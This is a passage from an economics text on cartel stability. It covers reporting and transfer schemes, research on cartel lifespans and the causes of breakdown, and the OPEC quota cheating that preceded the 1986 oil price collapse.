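5. The cartel either continues or breaks down into ordinary competition. Breakdown is more likely the lower the total of reported sales.

The payment removes the reason to undercut. Suppose there are five firms and z is 20 cents. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 20 cents and loses its 5-cent share of the payment the rival would have made, so each sale costs it 25 cents on top of the cost of production. With n firms, the extra cost is nz/(n − 1). Each firm then sets its price as if production cost that much more, which makes charging the agreed price in its own interest. A larger z supports a higher price.

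All this depends on honest reports, and the last step is there to secure them. Leaving out one unit saves z, but it lowers the reported total and so raises the chance of a breakdown. Let m be total sales, φ(m) the chance of breakdown when firms report that total, V the value of staying in the cartel and Vᴺ the value of competing without one. A firm reports truthfully if, on average over the totals it thinks possible:

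δ(V − Vᴺ) × [φ(m − 1) − φ(m)] ≥ z

If z is 20 cents and a breakdown would cost the firm 1 million dollars in present value, each unreported unit must raise the chance of a breakdown by at least 1 in 5 million to deter underreporting. At that threshold, hiding a million units would save the firm 200,000 dollars but raise the risk by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of the same amount. Firms also have no reason to overstate their sales, because they would have to pay more, and a reported total higher than the market could have bought would make a breakdown more likely. If a firm refuses to pay, the cartel is certain to end.

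The scheme works only if demand is fairly predictable, because a month of low demand looks the same as a month in which members underreport their sales. In a simple case where every level of demand within a range is equally likely, the highest level must be less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest, where n is the number of firms. The ratio must therefore be below 3 for three firms, 2 for four, and 1.25 for ten. Reported sales also fall if outsiders take customers from the cartel, even when every member has told the truth.

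Transfers therefore make price wars rarer but do not eliminate them. Some risk of breakdown has to remain even when all the reports are honest, because otherwise members would have no reason to report honestly. The documents offer the least support for this part of the theory. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little sign that members discussed what would make them abandon the agreement, and even the steel agreement did not specify what would happen to a country that refused to pay. The two researchers assume that members understood the danger without stating it. The reports and payments are well documented, however, and the Commission found that the sales figures exchanged at a meeting of the carbonless paper cartel were accurate.

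### Which cartels leave records

The records of these few cases survive for reasons related to how the cartels worked. The railways could hire car counters openly because their cartel was legal. The Sugar Institute had a lawyer, investigators and an official code. The chemical companies kept written scorecards to police one another, and the authorities later used these to convict them. Groups that fell out at their first meeting, or that relied on an informal understanding and a shared price list, left far fewer records, so the surviving papers probably make a typical cartel's monitoring look more careful than it is.

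The records also have gaps. The railway data contain the rates that members were supposed to charge, so a price war that began with secret discounts may appear a week or more late. Placé's notes cover only eighteen months and give only one refiner's view. The chemical cartels' documents omit the prices members charged each other for the compensating purchases, so nobody can work out how much it cost a member to exceed its quota.

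## How long cartels last and what ends them

A few well-documented cartels cannot show how often each kind of ending occurs, so economists have collected samples of dozens or hundreds of cartels and noted when each one began, when it stopped and, where they could, why. Levenstein and Suslow compared nine such samples in their 2006 survey and later built two more. The first, which they analysed in 2011, covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Their *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) examines the second, which covers 524 cartels that the U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013.

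| Cartels studied | Average life in years |
|---|---|
| International, 1819–1964 (two samples) | 3.8 and 4.6 |
| International, 1888–1984 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 | 3.7 or 8.3 |
| American legal export associations, 1918–1965 | 5.3 (median) |
| American, prosecuted 1950–1969 | 7.5 |
| American, prosecuted 1955–1997 | 5.4 |
| Japanese legal export cartels | 10 |
| International, prosecuted in the 1990s | about 5 |
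| International, convicted since 1990 | 8.1 |
| American, prosecuted 1961–2013 | 6.2 |

The lifespans of individual cartels vary far more than these averages. In the 2006 survey's samples, about half the cartels lasted less than five years, while between 12 and 37 percent lasted more than ten. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only one year and about twice as many lasted four to six. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, for example, began in January 1990 and had ended by November. At the other extreme, the De Beers diamond cartel ran for a century before its first breakdown. Levenstein and Suslow also collected case studies of 19 industries, covering about fifty cartels. The mean life of those cartels was 14 years but the median was only six, because a few lasted for many decades.

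Five or six years is not obviously short for a cartel, since about 62 percent of new American firms in the 1960s and 1970s closed within five years and 80 percent within ten. This comparison makes cartels look somewhat more durable than it should, because their members are mostly established firms rather than new ones.

How long a cartel lasts also depends on what the researcher counts as its end. Aluminium producers made six agreements between 1901 and 1931, each lasting two to five years. Eckbo counted them as six cartels, but another researcher who sees price wars as a normal part of collusion, as Green and Porter did, might count fewer. Even members can disagree about whether a cartel ended. Two makers of organic peroxides told the European Commission that one cartel had ended around 1992 and another had replaced it, while a third maker described a single cartel going through a difficult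 period.

The two figures for 1920–1939 differ because the lower one covers only the 28 cartels that the Second World War did not cut short. The other 43 include many of the longest-lived, and counting them raises the average to 8.3 years.

### Entry, quarrels and cheating

Levenstein and Suslow base their conclusion that entry and failure to adjust damage cartels more than cheating does mainly on the 19 case studies. Entry by outsiders was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the roughly fifty cartels. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over shares after conditions changed, ended about a quarter. War ended 15 percent and legal action a little over 10 percent, while cheating ended only three cartels.

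The larger samples in the same survey look different. This table converts their percentages into numbers of cartels.

| Sample | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitute goods | War, law or other outside events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 17 | 12 | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Suslow | 71 | 17 | 11 | 43 |

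(Griffin gave some cartels more than one cause, so that row adds up to more than 54.)

Entry did not end more cartels than cheating and disagreement combined in any of these samples. But the researchers put secret cheating in the same category as open disagreement over quotas. If the case studies are sorted the same way, cheating and disagreement together account for about three endings in ten, which is close to the share for entry. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the case studies, disagreement ended many more cartels than cheating did, but Levenstein and Suslow chose this small set of cartels for the quality of the research, not at random.

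Dick found that among American export associations, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. This gives some further support to the importance of entry, since outsiders take time to expand. Dick, Marquez and Suslow also each found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market.

For the 81 more recent cartels, Levenstein and Suslow recorded these causes:

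| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that followed from another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Investigation from other sources, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Here, entry and cheating ended about the same number of cartels. Entry clearly ended the vitamin B6 cartel, which gave up in 1994 after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. Cheating was also common in many cartels that ended for other reasons.

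A firm may apply for amnesty because competition from an outsider has already made its cartel nearly worthless. While under investigation over vitamins, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel and was expanding, so the agreement no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc kept quiet about another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

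### What raises or lowers the risk

Counting causes does not show which features help a cartel survive. For that, Levenstein and Suslow estimated a hazard model. A cartel's hazard is the chance that it will end this year, given that it has survived until now. The model assumes that all cartels of the same age share a baseline hazard, which each feature multiplies by a fixed number called a hazard ratio:

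hazard = baseline hazard at that age × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × …

A ratio of 4 raises a cartel's 5 percent chance of ending this year to 20 percent, and a ratio of 0.14 lowers it to 0.7 percent. Levenstein and Suslow estimated separate ratios for closure by the authorities and for "natural death", which includes cheating, entry and amnesty applications. In estimating the ratios for natural death, they counted a cartel closed by the authorities as still intact when it left the study. This method is valid only if the authorities were not especially likely to catch cartels that were about to collapse anyway.

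| Feature | Ratio for natural death | Ratio for closure by authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Active trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Retaliation against a cheat | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Division of markets or customers | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| A member that cannot cover its interest payments | 3.41 | not estimated |
| Any year after 1995 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
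| Each additional member | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) |

(The ratio for interest payments comes from a version of the model with 73 cartels, because some had no members with public accounts.)

A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, such as the purchases between members in lysine and citric acid. Their risk of natural death was 86 percent lower than that of otherwise similar cartels. Theory predicts that such payments help cartels last, but they may not explain the whole difference, because firms that trust one another enough to agree on compensation would probably have stayed together longer even without it.

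Trade associations helped cartel members communicate and settle disputes, but they also left written evidence and made cartels easier to notice.

The number of members made no measurable difference to how long cartels lasted, although in theory larger groups should find restraint harder. In Posner's sample of American prosecutions, 64 percent of cartels with more than ten firms survived at least six years, compared with 52 percent of smaller ones. These samples contain only groups that formed a cartel, so they do not show how many large groups tried and failed, or never tried. The large groups that succeeded usually had a trade association to run the cartel.

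Levenstein and Suslow write that cartels that acted to keep outsiders out were somewhat less likely to break up. But in their tables, these cartels were about twice as likely to break up, though most of the estimates are not statistically significant. Cartels probably fought outsiders mainly when outsiders were already a threat.

### Impatience and interest rates

A firm close to bankruptcy discounts future profits heavily, since it may not survive to collect them. A cartel with such a member had more than three times the usual risk of natural death. Ordinary changes in the interest rate on three-month U.S. Treasury bills had no significant effect on that risk.

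The longer American sample gave a different result. Levenstein and Suslow estimated a hazard model for 247 of the 524 cartels, leaving out bid-rigging and cases with missing data. They found that each additional percentage point in the real interest rate, measured as the ten-year government bond rate minus inflation, raised the hazard of breakup by about 8 percent. Financial weakness had no significant effect this time, but most members were private companies, so the researchers had to use figures for listed firms in the same industry.

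The effect appeared only in the American data, perhaps because interest rates swung much more widely in the half-century from 1961 than in the period when most of the international cartels operated. The effect is also modest, as the theory would suggest, because a difference of a few percentage points should matter only to cartels that could barely hold together.

Neither study found a clear effect of recessions on breakup. Earlier samples did, but those included the Great Depression.

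### Did tougher enforcement shorten cartels' lives?

In 1995 the executive Mark Whitacre helped the FBI expose the lysine cartel, and American and European authorities then began to pursue international cartels much harder. Judging by the ratios in the table, both risks roughly quadrupled after that year. The risk of natural death could rise too because that category includes amnesty applications, which stronger leniency policies gave members a reason to file.

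The sample probably exaggerates this change because all 81 cartels in it were still active after 1990. A cartel that formed in 1980 and collapsed in 1985 would have been left out, so the sample has many cartel-years from before 1990 but no endings in that period. This makes cartels look more stable before 1990 than they were. It also helps explain why the cartels in this sample lasted 8.1 years on average, longer than those in most other samples.

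This problem affects the American data much less because they start in 1961. They show no clear change in the hazard after the Department of Justice strengthened its amnesty policy in 1993. The hazard ratio is 1.08, and the data are compatible with ratios from 0.78 to 1.50. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that prosecutors shifted their effort from small local cartels to large international ones, so the risk may have fallen for the small cartels and risen for the large ones.

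They also found slightly fewer new cartels after 1993, which could mean the policy deterred some firms. The effect is only marginally significant. A cartel that formed in 2005 and was not discovered until 2013 is missing from the count, so some decline would appear even if firms were forming cartels as often as before.

### Do punishments break cartels or only accompany their breakdown?

Levenstein and Suslow concluded that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." The hazard ratio of 4.11 could mean either that retaliation destroys cartels or that cartels already in trouble are the ones that retaliate.

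Timing cannot settle this, because Levenstein and Suslow recorded only whether a cartel ever retaliated, not when. A price war in a cartel's first year therefore counts the same as one in its last. There are also few cases, since only 19 percent of the cartels, or about 15, ever retaliated. When the researchers added a measure of industry concentration, which reduced the sample to 57 cartels, the ratio fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

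Retaliation is associated with early breakdown despite a bias in the opposite direction. A cartel that lasts twenty years has more opportunities to retaliate than one that lasts two, which should make retaliation look like a sign of a lasting cartel.

In the best-documented example, Løgstør, a maker of insulated heating pipes, refused terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB. ABB reacted angrily and prices in the major markets then fell by 20 percent, but the producers kept meeting and the cartel survived. Levenstein and Suslow observe that retaliation often reflected disagreement about what the terms should be, as well as breaches of them. Members who cannot agree on terms are likely both to retaliate against each other and to break up the cartel.

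Penalties agreed in advance also seem to work differently from retaliation. Suslow found that cartels between the world wars lasted longer if they had self-imposed penalties. A penalty that deters cheating rarely has to be used, so a cartel with an effective threat could appear in the data as one that never punished anyone. Poor information could also link retaliation to early collapse, since it sets off more price wars and leaves members with less to lose if the cartel ends.

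Retaliation therefore looks more like a symptom of instability than its main cause, although a costly price war could still end a weak cartel. The finding counts against relying on price wars as the usual way to enforce an agreement, but it doesn't support removing penalties altogether.

### What caught cartels reveal about the rest

Most of these samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and researchers have disagreed about which way this biases the results. Levenstein and Suslow thought it made cartels look longer-lived, because short ones may end before anyone notices them. Bryant and Eckard, who studied American prosecutions in 1991, suggested the opposite, because a cartel that escapes detection can continue.

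Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, worked out when each view is right. In their model, an active cartel has some chance each year of collapsing and some chance of being discovered. If those chances are the same for all cartels, the discovered ones are an unbiased sample. Discovery shortens cartels' lives, but it catches the same proportion of cartels in every age group.

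The average lifespan of discovered cartels can be a biased estimate of the average for all cartels when cartels differ in their chances of collapse or discovery. Suppose the authorities discover 10 percent of cartels each year, and half of all cartels have a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse while the other half have a 30 percent chance. All cartels then last 4.8 years on average, but discovered ones last 5.7, because many fragile cartels collapse before anyone finds them. Suppose instead that all cartels have a 10 percent yearly chance of collapse, but half have a 5 percent yearly chance of discovery and half a 30 percent chance. The average for all cartels is still 4.8 years, but discovered ones last only 4.0, because easily caught cartels are over-represented and end sooner.

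Harrington and Wei estimated how far the average lifetime of caught cartels might differ from that of all cartels. They used 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They considered a wide range of possible chances of collapse and discovery, and gave more weight to the combinations that best fitted the observed lifetimes. They concluded that the average for caught cartels could be up to 15 percent too low or 10 percent too high, so the true average lay between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. A cartel had about a 17 percent chance of ending in any given year.

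This result gives some reassurance about the averages, but it depends on the mathematical form that Harrington and Wei assumed for the differences between cartels. That form largely rules out a group of cartels that almost never collapse and almost never get caught, and nobody can observe such a group. They also took the official starting dates as correct, although many cartels probably began before the earliest date that prosecutors could prove.

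The lifetimes of caught cartels also reveal very little about how many escape. Many studies had treated an estimate of about 15 percent a year as the chance of getting caught, when it is the chance of ending for any reason. Harrington admits he made this mistake too. If cartels have a 17 percent chance of ending each year, a 2 percent yearly chance of discovery would mean that the authorities eventually catch about one in nine, while a 15 percent chance would mean about six in seven. The data on lifetimes fit both cases equally well.

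Registers of legal cartels avoid the problem of detection. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway and Sweden all at some time allowed cartels that registered with the government. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate by Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen that a legal cartel in Finnish manufacturing had a 4 percent chance of ending in any year from 1951 to 1990. At a constant rate, that implies an average life of 25 years, compared with about six for the illegal American cartels.

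Registers also let researchers compare industries with and without cartels. A 1956 law required British firms to register their agreements, and Symeonidis classed 71 of 151 industries as collusive. Collusion was more common in capital-intensive industries, where entry is harder, and in markets with moderate growth than in those where demand was falling or growing fast.

The gap between 4 and 17 percent does not measure the effect of antitrust law. Legal cartels had no prosecutors to fear, but they could also meet openly, write down their terms and hire staff to check compliance. Finland and the United States differ in many other ways. An agreement can also stay in force on paper after it has stopped affecting prices. A British government survey of cartels before the Second World War found industries whose members had carried out their agreements only in part or not at all.

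## How quota cheating and outside supply led to the 1986 oil price collapse

Between 1979 and 1985, OPEC lost almost half its sales while trying to hold up the price of oil, and then the price fell by half in five months. Supply from outside OPEC, slow changes in demand, hidden cheating on quotas and a quarrel over shares all contributed, and economists disagree about which mattered most.

| Year | Price in dollars per barrel | OPEC output | Saudi output | Output outside OPEC |
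|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 21.67 | 30.6 | 9.5 | 32.1 |
| 1980 | 33.89 | 26.6 | 9.9 | 33.0 |
| 1981 | 37.05 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 33.6 |
| 1982 | 33.55 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 34.7 |
| 1983 | 29.30 | 17.5 | 5.1 | 35.8 |
| 1984 | 28.88 | 17.4 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| 1985 | 26.99 | 16.2 | 3.4 | 37.8 |
| 1986 | 14.00 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 38.0 |

(Output is in millions of barrels a day, or b/d, from the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004), a U.S. government publication. It counts two small members, Ecuador and Gabon, as outside OPEC. The price is what American refiners paid for imported oil, from the same agency.)

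### Two price rises and their delayed effects

American refiners paid about $4 a barrel for imported oil in 1973 and an average of $12.52 in 1974, after Arab producers cut supplies during the autumn 1973 war with Israel. The next jump began with the revolution in Iran, where output fell from 5.2 million b/d in 1978 to 1.7 million in 1980. War between Iran and Iraq then took more oil off the market. According to *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately 1986), buyers made the shortage worse by adding 1 to 2 million b/d to their stocks. OPEC's members treated the panic price for single cargoes as a guide to what the market would bear for years to come, and raised their contract prices too far.

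Few experts saw the mistake at the time. Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum compared ten models of the oil market in 1980 and 1981, and none projected a lower price in 2000 than in 1980. Only one projected a fall in demand for OPEC's oil as large as the one that followed.

Buyers cut their oil use only slightly when prices first rose, but much more over time. Gately put the price elasticity of demand for oil at 0.05 within a year and 0.37 in the long run for the United States, and at 0.20 and 1.00 for West Germany. Buyers were therefore still adjusting to the first price rise when the next one came. A recession and the end of American price controls reduced demand further, and world consumption fell by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983.

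Outside producers were also slow to respond. Their output rose by 12.8 million b/d between 1973 and 1985, according to the Energy Information Administration, but most of the new fields started up after 1976. British and Norwegian output, mostly from the North Sea, rose from almost nothing to 3.3 million b/d, and Mexico's rose from 0.5 million to 2.7 million. Soviet output also grew by 3.3 million b/d, nearly all of it before 1980. Alaska produced 1.8 million b/d by 1985, which roughly made up for the decline of older American fields. These producers had already spent so much on exploration and equipment that the falling prices of the early 1980s did not stop them, and their total output rose every year.

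OPEC's output fell by 14.4 million b/d between 1979 and 1985. Outsiders' growth accounts for 5.7 million of that, and lower world output for the other 8.7 million. (The second figure overstates the fall in consumption, because companies were filling storage tanks in 1979.)

### Quotas and the price cut of 1983

OPEC introduced formal quotas in April 1982, but output and prices kept falling. The oil economist Morris Adelman recalls in a comment on Gately's paper that Saudi Arabia broke up a meeting of the members in January 1983. Within two months they had agreed on new quotas. They also cut the official price of their benchmark, a light Saudi crude, from $34 to $29 a barrel. Saudi Arabia became the swing producer, supplying whatever demand remained after the other members had sold their oil.

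The lower price did not win back customers. Producers outside OPEC added another 2 million b/d by 1985, and demand hardly grew. Gately thinks the weak demand was predictable, given the earlier price rises and slow economic growth, but some members may have been hoping for a recovery like that of 1975–78. In October 1984 OPEC lowered its overall ceiling to 16 million b/d, of which Saudi Arabia could produce 4.35 million.

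### Selling more than the quota on paper

By early 1985, 12 of OPEC's 13 members were producing at or above their quotas, according to the CIA's *OPEC* (1985), a secret assessment from June. In April, Nigeria produced 1.6 million b/d against a quota of 1.3 million, the United Arab Emirates 1.2 million against 0.95 million, and Iran 2.7 million against 2.3 million. The 12 members other than Saudi Arabia together exceeded their quotas by almost 1.5 million b/d, or 12 percent.

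To sell the extra oil, a member had to undercut the official price, and barter was a convenient way to hide the discount. The CIA (1985) described a deal in which Nigeria would send Brazil 95,000 b/d for $950 million of goods. If the deal ran for a year, as most did, the price on paper was about $27.40 a barrel. But if Brazil charged 10 percent more for the goods than they were worth, Nigeria was really getting less than $25 a barrel. The CIA estimated that barter accounted for as much as half of Iran's oil exports. Libya had been paying for Soviet arms with at least 100,000 b/d since 1982.

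Members could also exploit doubts about how much they produced. Condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas, sells much like crude, so a member that leaves it out of its crude figures can export more without appearing to break its quota. For 1984, OPEC's statistical bulletin put the group's output at 16.3 million barrels a day, according to *OPEC and Oil Prices*, by the trade newsletter *Middle East Economic Survey* (MEES). MEES's own estimate (1985) was 17.2 million, and the American government's was higher still. That gap was almost as large as the overproduction the members were arguing about.

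OPEC had an independent auditor who reported on output and exports, so poor information was only part of the problem. Many members knew they were overproducing but needed the money. The eight poorer members owed almost $130 billion abroad, a third more than in 1980, and Nigeria's foreign reserves covered less than two months of imports. In the repeated-game model, these members had low discount factors, meaning they gave little weight to future income. Adelman argued that governments in this position discount future income by 20 percent a year or more.

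### Saudi Arabia pays for the others' cheating

The swing-producer arrangement made cheating safer. If Saudi Arabia cut its output by a barrel for each extra barrel that others sold, the price held and the cheating members kept the full gain from their extra sales. Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*, identified this as the basic defect of the strategy. The arrangement transferred revenue from Saudi Arabia, which kept the agreement, to the members that broke it.

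The same thing can happen in the two-producer example, where each has a quota of 22.5 units and the agreed price is 55. Suppose B defends that price by cutting its own output to keep the total at 45 units. B earns 45 on each unit, so once A makes more than 25 units, B sells fewer than 20 and earns less than the 900 it would get with no agreement. A therefore needs to exceed its quota by only about a ninth before B does better by giving up. Saudi Arabia had twelve fellow members exceeding or testing their quotas, and none of them alone could keep their combined output from rising too far.

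Saudi output dropped to 2.2 million barrels a day by August 1985, less than a quarter of its 1980 average. The country was producing 15 percent of OPEC's oil, although its quota entitled it to 27 percent. At American import prices, the value of its output fell from about $364 million a day in 1981 to an average of $91 million a day in 1985.

The Saudis could not have held their output down for long. The CIA put their liquid foreign assets at $95 billion, a third less than three years earlier, and expected an annual budget deficit of about $20 billion if output averaged 2 million b/d. At 1.5 million b/d, they would have had nothing left to export. They were also subsidising Iraq's war against Iran, while their low output left room for Iran to sell more oil and fund its side of the war. In June, King Fahd warned the other members that Saudi Arabia would stop supporting the price if they kept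 breaking the rules. The CIA still thought the Saudis would hesitate to act alone.

### Netback pricing

Saudi Arabia could not win back buyers at the official price, because other crudes were selling for less. In September 1985 it reportedly signed contracts of a new kind with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says*. These contracts used netback pricing, which works backwards from what refined products such as petrol and heating oil sell for:

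price of crude = value of the products − freight − refining cost − refiner's margin

Suppose the products from a barrel sell for $30, freight costs $1, refining costs $2 and the agreed margin is $1. The refiner then pays $26 for the crude. If the products sell for only $20, it pays $16 and still makes $1. A refiner that had bought the same barrel at a fixed price of $26 would have lost $9. A cargo takes weeks to ship and refine, so few refiners want to buy at a fixed price in a falling market.

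With its margin guaranteed, a refiner could earn more only by processing more crude. If many refiners did so, the extra output would lower product prices, and under the formula the producer would bear the whole fall. The formula set no minimum price for crude, so refiners had no reason to stop buying as the price dropped.

Netback contracts spread quickly. MEES's *Saudi Arabia Signs Netback Oil Supply Deal with French Firms* (1985) reported a six-month agreement for 50,000 b/d, and four later Saudi deals covered 235,000 b/d. Kuwait adopted the Saudi formula for a customer in Taiwan. OPEC's output rose from an average of 14.9 million b/d in the third quarter of 1985 to 18.1 million in November, according to MEES's *OPEC Crude Output Tops 18mn b/d in November* (1985).

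It is less clear whether netback pricing itself caused the price collapse. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Oil Markets and Prices* calls the effects of netback pricing catastrophic, whereas the trade article *What else did the price crash do* treats netback pricing as a consequence of the crash. The extra oil would have lowered the price under any contract, but Saudi Arabia could hardly have sold so much more so quickly if refiners had borne the risk of a falling price.

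### The fall and the return to quotas

Low stocks and the approach of winter helped hold the price up at first. The monthly series *U.S. Crude Oil Imported Acquisition Cost by Refiners* shows $27.12 a barrel for November 1985 and $24.93 for January 1986. The price then fell to $18.11 in February, $14.22 in March and a low of $10.91 in July, 60 percent below the November price. Some open-market prices fell further, from about $32 to under $10.

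In the discussion of Gately's paper, the economist Robert Pindyck doubted that the extra oil from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf producers could explain the whole price collapse. Nearly 3 million b/d had come onto the market, but it had taken a loss of 8 million b/d to raise the price from $14 to $32 between 1979 and 1981. If buyers were as responsive in 1986 as those figures imply, the extra oil would have lowered the price by only about 28 percent. With Gately's one-year estimates of the price elasticity of demand, which average about 0.09 across six large countries, the fall would be about 45 percent, close to what happened. Pindyck also blamed a warm North American winter and weak economic growth. In December 1985, he added, traders were already paying only $23 for oil to be delivered six months later, so they had expected part of the fall.

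OPEC's members tried to restore a ceiling in the spring. They agreed on 16.3 million b/d, but by July they were producing more than 19.5 million, and Saudi Arabia refused to be the only one keeping to its quota, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*. In Geneva in August, nearly all of them agreed to cut output from September. Qatar had by then dropped netback pricing. In December the members agreed on quotas for 1987 and an official price of $18. By July 1987 American refiners were paying $19.26, well above the low but far below the price OPEC had defended in 1985.

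### Was it a punishment?

Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, used game theory to explain the collapse. They found that Saudi Arabia stopped acting as swing producer when its profit fell below the level Cournot's model predicts without an agreement. Saudi Arabia then drove the price down to the level the same model predicts. Afterwards, it seems to have followed a tit-for-tat strategy, overproducing when other members did.

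The king's warning and Saudi Arabia's production both fit this account. Hartshorn's *Netbacks and the Price Collapse* describes the country's stated aim as getting back to its quota of 4.35 million b/d. It could have produced much more if it had wanted to flood the market, since it had pumped almost 10 million b/d in 1980. It seems instead to have stopped cutting its own output to offset other members' cheating.

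Cheating cannot explain most of Saudi Arabia's lost output, however. In the third quarter of 1985, OPEC produced 15.1 million b/d and Saudi Arabia 2.5 million, according to Griffin's comment on Gately's paper. If every other member had kept to its quota, Saudi Arabia could have sold about 3.4 million without lowering the price, still almost a million below its quota. Lower demand and outside supply had reduced the total that OPEC could sell at that price.

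Griffin also doubted that tit for tat deterred cheating afterwards. A member could announce that its quota was unfair and that it would produce more from then on. If the others believed it would not back down, they gained nothing by overproducing in return.

### Was it aimed at outsiders?

Gately attributed the collapse to a decision by Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours to take back a larger share of the market. He simulated demand for OPEC's oil at different starting prices. At $26, demand would not have recovered to 25 million b/d until 1997, and the Gulf producers would have had to restrict output for most of that time. At $18 it would have recovered by 1994, and at $10 by 1990. Cutting the price to $18 would have cost Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar almost no revenue in 1986, because they had so much idle capacity. Other members had little spare capacity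 and would have lost a lot of revenue.

At the American import price, the value of Saudi output fell by about 25 percent in 1986, and that of the other OPEC members' output fell by 46 percent. Gately thought that $12 a barrel was too low even for the Saudis and that they would cut output on their own if necessary. Griffin disagreed and called the price cut a gamble they could not lose, because either it would frighten the others into keeping their quotas and the price would recover, or cheap oil would increase demand for the Gulf's huge reserves for decades.

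The low price stopped producers outside OPEC from increasing their total output but did not drive them out. They produced 37.8 million b/d in both 1985 and 1989. OPEC supplied all the growth in world output over those four years, 5.9 million b/d. Output from high-cost American fields fell by about 15 percent, while Norway's nearly doubled.

### Or had the price become unsustainable?

Mabro (1986), in *The impact of oil prices on demand, supplies and the petroleum industry*, attributed the crisis to falling demand and growing outside supply, which together left OPEC unable to stabilise the price. Griffin tried to measure how far the price was from the profit-maximising level. He used the Lerner index, the gap between price and cost as a fraction of the price. For a group maximising its profit, the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for the group's own oil. Griffin put that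 elasticity at 4.5 in 1985 for Saudi Arabia, its Gulf neighbours and Libya, so their index should have been about 0.22, but it was 0.78.

By this measure, the price had been too high for the group's long-run interest since 1974. The exact figures are doubtful because they depend on uncertain elasticities and on Griffin's estimate of what it costs a country to use up oil it could have sold later. Still, oil averaged between $14 and $19 a barrel in each of the next four years, which supports his view that $27 could not last. But an unsustainable price can decline gradually, as this one had since 1981, and Saudi Arabia's decision best explains why it fell by half in a few months. That decision also resulted from how the members had divided the lost sales. If they had divided them more evenly, Saudi Arabia would have had less reason to make it, and the price might have kept falling slowly.

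It is hard to say whether the decision paid off for Saudi Arabia. The value of its output did not return to the 1985 level until 1989, and *Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2016) cites its authors' own estimate from September 1986 that pursuing market share would cost OPEC dearly. But Behar and Ritz (2017), who modelled a similar Saudi decision in 2014, point out that profits after such a switch should be compared with what the producer would have earned by continuing to defend the price, not with its profits before the switch. In August 1985, a further output cut of 0.7 million b/d would have left Saudi Arabia with no oil to export.

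## Forty years of OPEC quota data and the departure of the United Arab Emirates

After the price collapse of 1986, OPEC returned to quotas and has used them most of the time since, so researchers can compare four decades of quotas with each member's actual output. Members have usually exceeded their quotas. It is harder to tell whether the quotas reduce output at all, because nobody can observe what members would have produced without them.

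### Why a cartel is hard to tell from competing producers

In *OPEC Behavior* (1985), Griffin tested four explanations of each member's output: that members share the market as a cartel, that they compete, that each aims for a target revenue, and that output depends on who holds the rights to the oil. He used quarterly data from 1971 to 1983 and concluded that a loose form of market sharing fitted best, according to Youhanna's *A Note on Modelling Opec Behavior 1983–1989* (1994). Smith's *Inscrutable OPEC?* (2003) reports that Griffin could reject fixed market shares for ten of eleven members and competition for five, but could not reject looser sharing for any of them. Jones extended the tests to 1983–1988 and rejected competition for only two members.

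Smith thought this was weak evidence of a cartel. Competing producers also raise and cut output together when demand changes, and Griffin had no data on costs, which tended to rise with the oil price. Most of Griffin's data also predate the quotas.

Tests that compare price with cost do little better. Suppose Saudi Arabia alone sets the price and has 12 percent of world output. With the elasticities Smith used, 0.5 for world demand and 0.3 for other producers' supply, the most profitable gap between price and cost is about 16 percent of the price. Estimates of that cost have a standard deviation of about half their value. A standard test would then detect the price-setting only about one time in ten, and would wrongly report it one time in twenty if there were none.

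Smith also found plain mistakes in the literature. Alhajji and Huettner had reported that demand for OPEC's oil was too inelastic for a profit-maximising cartel. Their elasticity of 0.16 for early 1983 would be right only if OPEC had produced 119 percent of the world's oil. With OPEC's actual share of 30 percent, the elasticity is 1.5, which is high enough for a profit-maximising cartel.

Smith's own test needs no data on costs or demand. He counted how often a producer's output moved in the opposite direction to the rest of its group. Competing producers should do this about half the time, by chance. Members of a smoothly run cartel should do it more often, because the cartel shifts production between them as their costs change. From 1973 to 2001, producers outside OPEC moved against the rest of their group in 45.8 percent of months, but OPEC members did so in only 33.0 percent.

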